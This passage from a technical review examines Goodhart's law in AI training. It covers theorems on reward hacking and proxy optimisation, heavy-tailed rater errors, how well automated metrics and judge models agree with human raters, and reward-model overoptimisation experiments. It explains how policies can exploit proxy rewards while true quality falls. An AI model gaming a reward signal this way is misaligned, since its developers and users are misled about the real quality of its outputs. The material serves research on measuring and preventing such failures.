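They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. People care about the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The developers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

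Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, which both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total value of 16. As the optimiser moves attention towards revenue and engagement, the total value rises to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10. It can still rise to 14.1, but only if diversity and well-being fall to zero, which makes the total value 14.1 as well, lower than at the start.

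In this example the damage is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. In that case, optimisation eventually pushes overall value below any given level if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition.

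To prove it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider all possible states with at least a given level of value. The second condition guarantees that one state in this set has the set's highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can raise the score by sacrificing a little of an omitted attribute. States with higher scores therefore exist, and they all fall below the given level of value. Any optimiser that keeps optimising will end up in one of them, whatever algorithm it uses.

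### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated whether there are simplified proxies that can never increase while the true reward falls. They call such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room. This proxy sometimes scores two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but it never scores the worse outcome higher.

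This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, 60% of the time, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy earns more than the second under the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but less under the true reward (0.6 against 1.5).

The main theorem is that, if a developer can adjust a policy's probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. The proof is simplest for policies that can choose randomly between two plans at the start. Suppose an unhackable proxy does not rank all policies equally, and the best and worst policies are mixed in varying proportions. For any third policy, some mixture earns the same true reward and some mixture earns the same proxy reward. If these mixtures were different, any mixture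 between them would beat the third policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. They must therefore be the same mixture, and since this holds for every policy, the two rewards give the same ranking.

The problem remains even when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. Choosing from a finite list of policies avoids it, because a non-trivial unhackable proxy then always exists. The main theorem applies to language models because training adjusts their probabilities in small steps.

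Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem, because their definition counts a proxy as hackable if it reverses any pair, however small the loss and however unlikely the optimiser is to find it. The noisy rater from the beginning of this section reverses a quarter of all pairs, yet optimising against it always helps on average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

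A less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes to Laidlaw and colleagues, distinguishes the two cases better. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. By this definition the noisy rater is not hackable, but the three-output rater is, because always writing C lowers quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

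### Rare but very large errors

Other results concern how often a rater makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any decaying exponential function of x. Wealth and financial losses are often heavy-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study errors that are independent of quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold greater than 1. Every output then needs a positive error to pass, and worse outputs need larger errors. The outcome depends on how far the passing outputs exceed the threshold.

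With normal errors, outputs that need a larger error to pass the threshold exceed it by less on average. Poor outputs that pass do so narrowly, and the best outputs still tend to score highest. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same for every output, so scores above the threshold give no further information about quality. If the errors average 0.1, average quality stops improving at 0.90. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the average excess grows in proportion to the error needed. Poor outputs that pass then tend to score highest, and raising the threshold lowers average quality until it returns to 0.5, the average without selection.

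El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the second result weak Goodhart, since further optimisation is useless, and the third strong Goodhart, since it does harm. From the power-law case they derive a rough limit on how selective a developer can safely be. If proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of outputs is risky. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. People do not agree nearly that well about the quality of a text. But these limits assume heavy-tailed errors and a quality that cannot exceed 1. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores become an excellent guide to quality.

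*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors when the reward is heavy-tailed, because some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy. They behave like the starting policy nearly all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous reward.

For example, suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy that receives a reward above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise acts like the original policy, raises the average reward by about 15 with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that receives more than a million in one case in 100,000 achieves the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an increase of 15 would require a divergence of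 at least 112 nats. When the large rewards come from errors, the policy's real quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues note that training will not necessarily find such a policy, because other policies also score very well.

They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the rater's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit.

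Independence turns out to be essential. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The rater makes no errors on outputs with a quality below −1 or above 1, and makes normally distributed errors on those in between. It is unbiased at every level of quality and has no heavy tails. But nearly all the highest scores belong to middling outputs with large errors, so the average quality of the selected outputs levels off at 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but errors of this kind still favour the better outputs among the middling ones.)

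In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, optimisation keeps raising quality even when they are correlated. They call this benign Goodhart because quality keeps rising even though the correlation between score and quality among the top outputs shrinks towards zero. In jointly normal models, optimisation can do harm only if the proxy was negatively correlated with quality from the start, and nobody would choose such a proxy. Quality can therefore rise and then fall only if the model is not jointly normal.

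In their other case, errors are heavy-tailed and the large ones mostly occur on poor outputs, and optimisation drives quality down to its minimum. Quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a very large error is then even more likely to belong to a very poor output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case just by making the tail heavier for worse outputs. Quality then falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

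El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which a recommendation algorithm adjusts its suggestions to a user's answers, and the user's tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. They simulated both a test user, who acts as the rater, and a "real" user, whose tastes drift more. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the two users' satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that did best in testing scored 61,099 there but only 986 with the "real" user, for whom the best candidate scored 56,539. Because both users are invented, this shows only that one wrong number in a simulator can be enough to make the best algorithm in testing a poor choice for the user it is meant for.

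### How well the assumptions fit real raters

The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic of these. BLEU penalises correct paraphrases, and a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews makes mistakes on particular kinds of text. A policy can learn to produce the kinds of text a rater overrates. Kwa and colleagues think this explains why Gao's gold scores fell even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

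Their evidence on tails comes from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling scores very highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, and would diverge from the chatbot by 13 nats because the chatbot is so unlikely to write that string. This is decent evidence against the heavy-tail scenario for these two models, though no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

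BLEU, ROUGE and a classifier's probability all lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot have heavy tails. This is a protection in reinforcement learning, because no single output can receive an enormous reward. It makes no difference in best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, because squeezing scores into a fixed range leaves their order unchanged. The scores in the three-output example are all between 0 and 1, and best-of-n still picks C.

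For a fixed formula, a developer can work out which output scores highest. With BLEU, it is the reference translation, which is harmless. With ROUGE recall and no length limit, it is any text that contains the whole reference, whatever else it contains. With a score for brevity, it is an empty text. Nobody knows in advance which text will score highest with a classifier or reward model, so extremal failure is a more serious risk for learned raters.

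Nearly all automated metrics leave out some quality that matters. ROUGE does not measure whether a summary is true, for example, or a sentiment classifier whether a review makes sense. But the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require a trade-off between qualities. A 100-word limit on a summary creates one, because every linking word that helps the reader takes the place of a word that could match the reference. If a policy can improve one quality without worsening another, leaving the second out of the score does not necessarily do any damage.

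### Stopping in time

Most of these theorems describe optimisation without end, but a developer can stop early, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that doing so can be safe. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value people would gain from devoting a little more of the limited resource to it. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, and the optimiser never sacrifices anything without a gain in the proxy, then small enough improvements in the proxy are also real improvements. The benefit predicted from the sensitivities is proportional to the size of the step, while the error in that prediction is proportional to the square of its size, so the benefit exceeds the error when the step is small enough.

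In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start out seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the developers are right to optimise them. The sensitivities become equal when all four attributes reach 5, and the developers should then stop or choose a new proxy. To know when that happens, they need a way to check the attributes they left out.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that developers of general-purpose AI can find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal of such a system or know how the errors are distributed. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation, with a safety margin.

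The argument for a margin is sound, but the claim about the default is weaker. It rests on theorems about particular distributions and on the judgement that the favourable ones are unlikely in practice. Developers can also ask people to judge the quality of outputs at several levels of optimisation. In the three-output example, judgements at n = 1, 4, 10 and 100 would show where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores at much higher levels of optimisation from curves fitted at lower ones. Such checks work only as far as people can recognise quality, and they may not be able to for some of the tasks Maier and colleagues have in mind.

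The protection that a limit on KL divergence gives also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the starting policy writes something disastrous once in a million outputs, best-of-16 will do so at most 16 times in a million, however badly the rater misjudges it. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the starting policy, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could stay within that limit and write the disastrous output about one time in six.

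## How closely automated scores match human judgement

In an agreement study, people and a program judge the same outputs, and researchers count how often the verdicts match. They don't train a model on the program's scores or use them to select outputs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that developers often cite high agreement as the reason for replacing human raters with a language model.

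### Measures of agreement

Pairwise agreement is how often the program and a person pick the same output from a pair. Guessing gives 50%. When people give scores instead of choices, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the scores. It is the share of pairs that the program and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.3 means 65% pairwise agreement.

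People also disagree with one another, so most studies report how often two people agree. A program can agree with people more often than that. Suppose that, for any pair of outputs, each rater has an 82% chance of picking the better one. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). A program that always picked the better output would agree with each rater 82% of the time. In this model, a program that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as one rater.

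### Single outputs and whole systems

An automated metric can rank systems correctly while ranking their individual outputs badly. Suppose systems A and B each translate ten sentences. People prefer A's translation of sentences 1 to 7 and B's translation of the other three. The metric scores A's translation higher for sentences 4 to 10 and B's higher for the first three. A wins seven of the ten comparisons in both cases, so the metric ranks the systems correctly. But it agrees with people on only four sentences (4 to 7), fewer than the five expected from random guessing.

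Metric scores are more reliable when averaged over many outputs because random errors cancel. Suppose each of system A's translations is 2 points better than system B's on a 100-point scale, and the metric's score for any translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The metric has a 53% chance of ranking A first on one sentence and a 99% chance on the average of 1,000 sentences.

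*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for 31 metrics. One of its datasets comes from a 2022 English-to-German competition, in which annotators marked the errors in 14 systems' translations of 1,315 short texts. The table gives Pearson correlations with the annotators' scores for five of the metrics. MetricX here is an earlier version of the Google metric described above, and chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words.

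| Metric | Whole systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The older version of COMET matches human judgement slightly better than the newer one on systems, but clearly worse on single translations. The figures for systems are rough because they rest on only 14 data points. The right-hand column matters more to a developer who wants to train a model or use best-of-n sampling, because both methods depend on scores for individual outputs.

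A judge model's consistent errors do not cancel out, and Dorner and colleagues prove that a weaker model can rank better models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers use its answers as the answer key. Model X gets the same 80 right and 10 more, but makes the same mistakes as the judge on the last 10, so it scores 90 against this key. Model Y gets all 100 right and scores only 80. Real models' mistakes overlap less neatly, but the order of ten leading models still changed a great deal when Dorner's team used a key supplied by Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of a broad multiple-choice test right.

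### Summaries in 2020

The best-known agreement tables are in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team had models summarise Reddit posts and hired labellers to compare the summaries. The team trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, to avoid the mismatch between raters and researchers that Ziegler's team had found. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

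In each pair, both summaries came from the same model, so a program could not do well just by recognising which model was better. The table shows how often an individual labeller agreed with another labeller and with several programs. The "supervised" model learned from human-written summaries. The "optimised" model then also went through reinforcement learning against a reward model. Both have 6.7 billion parameters.

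| Compared with a labeller | Supervised model's summaries | Optimised model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Length (longer is better) | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Amount copied from the post | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

On the supervised model's summaries, ROUGE did no better than counting words, even though it compares each summary with a human-written reference. The larger reward model did about as well as a second labeller. On news articles, which it had never seen in training, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. On the same news summaries, length agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and ROUGE 55.2%.

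All the figures are lower for the optimised model, including agreement between labellers, perhaps because its summaries were closer in quality and so harder to tell apart. Under the simple model of raters given earlier, if the only change were that labellers had become less consistent, the larger reward model's agreement would have fallen to about 64% and ROUGE's to about 55%. The reward model's actual agreement was close to that, at 62%. ROUGE's was lower, at 50%, which suggests that it no longer measured anything labellers cared about in these summaries. These estimates are rough because the 60.4% agreement between labellers has a standard error of about six points.

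Agreement of around two-thirds has remained common for open-ended text. The simulated raters in AlpacaFarm, for example, agreed with people 65% of the time.

### Translation in 2025

WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a competition for automated metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automated metrics on 16 language pairs, using translations from about 20 systems for each pair. For 14 of the pairs, human annotators marked errors and then scored the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For the other two, the score was calculated from the number and severity of the errors.

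To compare rankings of systems, the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how clear each difference between systems is. For every pair of systems, they ran a statistical test on the human scores to get a p-value for whether one system is better, then ran the same test on the metric's scores. The metric's accuracy on that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 give 0.72. For single outputs, the organisers checked how often each metric correctly ordered different systems' translations of the same text.

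Large language models did best at ranking translation systems, but on single translations they did worse than much simpler metrics that use a reference translation. The top three groups consisted of chrF and two older metrics, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare the embeddings of individual words. All three outranked the trained metrics that had done well in previous years.

Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. The choice of test material may partly explain it. The organisers picked source texts that were hard to translate, and asked people to score only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. They measured those differences with chrF, which could have favoured chrF and similar metrics. The result does show that success at ranking systems is a poor guide to success at scoring single outputs, even for recent language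 models, but one year's result is not a good reason to return to character-based metrics such as chrF.

### Subjective tasks

Many tasks have neither the reference texts nor the detailed rules for marking errors that translation has. Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with several alternatives on five tasks, of which only sentence simplification comes with reference texts. The table gives Kendall correlations with human feedback. The prompted judge is a language model given the original instructions for human raters. The judge and AutoMetrics both used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

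| Task and human feedback | Best published metric | Small model trained on the labels | Prompted judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, scored 1–100 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness, scored 1–5 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions, thumbs up or down | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code edits, accepted or rejected | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
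| Travel plans, scored 1–5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

For simplified sentences, AutoMetrics has a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, which means that it and people put about 66% of pairs in the same order. AutoMetrics improves on a prompted judge by a large amount for product descriptions and a tiny amount for chatbot helpfulness.

Of these, the small trained model is most like the classifiers developers use for sentiment or toxicity. It was trained directly on the human labels, but its scores on new examples had close to zero correlation with human labels in four of the five tasks. Ryan's team tried only one training recipe, so a better classifier may well be possible. Still, the result shows that training on human labels does not guarantee that a model will learn a subjective quality.

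All the correlations for code edits are low. Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion presumably depends on things that aren't in the text of the edit, such as what the programmer was about to type. The figures for travel plans are too uncertain to rank the methods, since the dataset has only 72 plans. When AutoMetrics ran on GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen, its correlation on travel plans was −0.03. This contradicts Ryan and colleagues' description of AutoMetrics as consistently the best option whichever model runs it.

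### What programs judge well and badly

Learned raters are good at detecting large errors of meaning. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in "the gunman kill police", their larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. It preferred a post's real title to a random one 98% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the model preferred the edited version 84% of the time, compared with 86% for other people.

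The reward model was much less accurate when the shorter text was better. When an edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it at the same rate. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. The model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

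For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even though the writers were not asking for advice. This may be because many of the other posts in its training data did ask for advice. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

Lavie and colleagues report that research teams built test sets to expose weaknesses in automated translation raters. The teams found that current raters can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. They also found systematic gender bias, unstable scores for very poor translations, and weak correlation with human scores for languages with little training data. In a separate part of the competition, programs had to mark where each error was and how serious it was. They did much worse than people, and their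 results varied widely between languages.

### Correcting a biased program with a few human labels

A program with a consistent bias can still reduce the cost of measurement if people check a sample of its scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this. The program scores a large number N of outputs. People score a smaller number n, and the program scores these as well. The estimate of the average human score is

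average automated score on the N outputs − average of (automated score − human score) on the n outputs.

The second term measures the program's bias, and subtracting it removes that bias from the estimate. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(Var(automated − human)/n + Var(automated)/N).

Suppose a company wants to know what average rating, from 0 to 100, people would give its chatbot's answers. A prompted judge scores 10,000 answers, and the average is 72. People and the judge both score a random sample of 200 other answers, and the judge's scores average 8 points higher than the people's. The corrected estimate is 72 − 8 = 64.

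Suppose also that the standard deviation is 20 for human ratings, 12 for the judge's scores and 16 for the difference between them. The margin of error is then 2.2 points. The 200 human ratings alone would give a margin of 2.8 points, and the company would need 309 to reduce it to 2.2. If the company had relied on the judge alone, it would have reported 72, which is 8 points too high, with a margin of error of only 0.2.

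This kind of false precision occurs with real metrics. Gao, Sicilia and Shi used only GEMBA, a prompted language model, to compute 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems. The intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Corrected with human labels, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

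If automated scores are only weakly related to human scores, the basic correction adds more noise than it removes. A later version therefore multiplies every automated score by a weight, which the analyst estimates from the labelled outputs. A weight of zero leaves only the human labels, so the best weight never gives a less precise result than those labels alone. But estimating the weight is unreliable with few labels. In simulations with only 20 labels, a standard significance test on the corrected estimate found a nonexistent difference up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A test that repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random kept this error rate near 5%.

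When automated scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the program's scores and people's. The correlation of 0.6 in the chatbot example therefore saves about 36%. For a comparison of two systems, the relevant correlation is between the human and automated score differences on the same inputs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated this saving for every pair of systems in their data. On the English-to-German translations, the best metric, a version of MetricX, saved an average of 15.5% of the human labels, and BLEU saved 1.3%. This version of MetricX had a correlation of 0.94 with people on whole systems. Even a metric that ranks systems almost perfectly can replace only a small part of the human work, because the saving depends on how closely its scores match people's on single outputs.

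### A limit on the saving

Dorner and colleagues prove that no more sophisticated correction can do much better. Their proof covers outputs that are either right or wrong, or that win or lose a comparison, when people label a random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, an unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many automated verdicts are available. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.56.

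Their main result is that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, as is common when a developer evaluates a new, stronger model. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, so each human label used alongside it is as informative as 1.8 labels without it. The least useful judge approves every answer. It is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

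The same example shows that a judge with a high agreement rate can still be biased. The model's true accuracy is 90%, but the first judge's estimate is 80% and the second's is 100%. With 90% agreement, an estimate can be off by up to 10 points in either direction. Without correction, such judges are certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true accuracies are more than 20 points apart, and leading models usually differ by much less.

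A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates can save more. If it makes a quarter as many, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner's team found possible savings above a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's degree of confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the savings slightly, but the factor still stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

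### Outputs that the program has selected

All these studies use outputs in the proportions in which some system produces them. When a developer selects outputs by the program's score, those proportions change and the measured agreement no longer applies, as in the three-output example.

In 2025, WMT's organisers published a provisional ranking of translation systems based on automated metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the ranking might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use a quality metric to choose among them. A metric's scores could match human judgement closely on ordinary translations and still be too high for these systems. The organisers based the official ranking on human evaluation instead.

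Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if the human labels were collected before the selection. In its basic form, it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same source. Suppose the company with the chatbot starts showing users whichever of 16 answers its judge scores highest. The judge overrated ordinary answers by 8 points, but it might overrate these winners by 20. Subtracting the old correction of 8 would leave the estimate 12 points too high, and the company could discover this only by asking people to rate the winners.

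## Experiments in which the simulator defines the truth

Asking people to rate the winners shows whether optimisation has gone too far, but tracing the whole curve requires ratings at dozens of levels of optimisation, and a new set for every proxy. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these ratings by treating the scores of a large reward model (the gold model) as the truth. As described earlier, they trained a smaller reward model (the proxy) on the gold model's labels, then optimised a policy against the proxy and tracked both models' scores. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, inconsistent raters cannot be the reason, because the same model produced the labels and scored the results.

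### The 2022 experiment

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The prompts came from the same project. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already trained on answers written by people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as the better answer. The team held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

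They optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they drew one large pool of answers per question and averaged over all subsets of n answers, which gives much steadier estimates than drawing n new answers each time. They also shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

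The table follows one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small proxy of 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
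| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selects the right answer, but further sampling replaces it with answers that only the proxy scores highly. The gold scores fluctuate because they come from a single question, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The last row also shows that the gold model is no substitute for a person, since it scores the pothole above the sponge.

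### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Each method needed its own formula:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast optimisation improves the true score at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, the failure Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal.

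The best-of-n curve is a parabola whose slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β). The gold score peaks there at α²/(4β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the highest score instead of the distance at which it occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times that distance. The gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance at the peak.

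Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are invented, but they give a curve of a realistic shape.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who stops at best-of-147 gains one standard deviation, most of it from the first six answers. Going on to 22,000 answers takes 150 times as much computation and loses a quarter of the gain.

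If α is 0.45 and β is 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.11, where d = e² (about 7.4) and the divergence is 55 nats. The gold score also declines more slowly than it does with best-of-n. Whatever the coefficients, at four times its peak's divergence, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its own. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and then reached a higher gold peak.

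The best-of-n formula correctly predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000, although Gao's team had chosen it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Curves fitted to the early part of a run also matched the later part, but the team had seen all the data when they chose the formula. This formula also cannot hold at the very start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

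### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores with both methods. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A small change in β can move the peak a long way because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, reducing β from 0.15 to 0.14 moves the peak from 55 to 84 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.11 to 1.28.

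More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data did not make up for the shortage, since four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss.

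They could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That peak grew linearly with the square root of log M. The fit is very close for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.992), though log M without the square root fits almost as well (0.990). Under either rule, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak by about as much as the one before, or slightly less. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 pairs at a time, so the gains may come as much from varied prompts as from more labels.

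Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL divergence of at most K nats, the gain in quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose that p is one in 1,000. With 30,000 comparisons, the second term is 4.1, so the bound stops rising after 4.1 nats. With 300,000 comparisons it stops rising after 6.4 nats. The first term also explains why Gao's best-of-n curve starts out as a straight line in d.

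This explains why the gold score reaches a ceiling, but not why it then falls. In the theory's best case, an answer's proxy score equals its expected gold score given the comparisons, so optimising the proxy never lowers the expected gold score. The expected gold score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the answers it scores highest.

The size of the policy made little difference, although a more capable model might have been expected to exploit the proxy faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also similar. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

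A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It held the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

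### What a gold model leaves out

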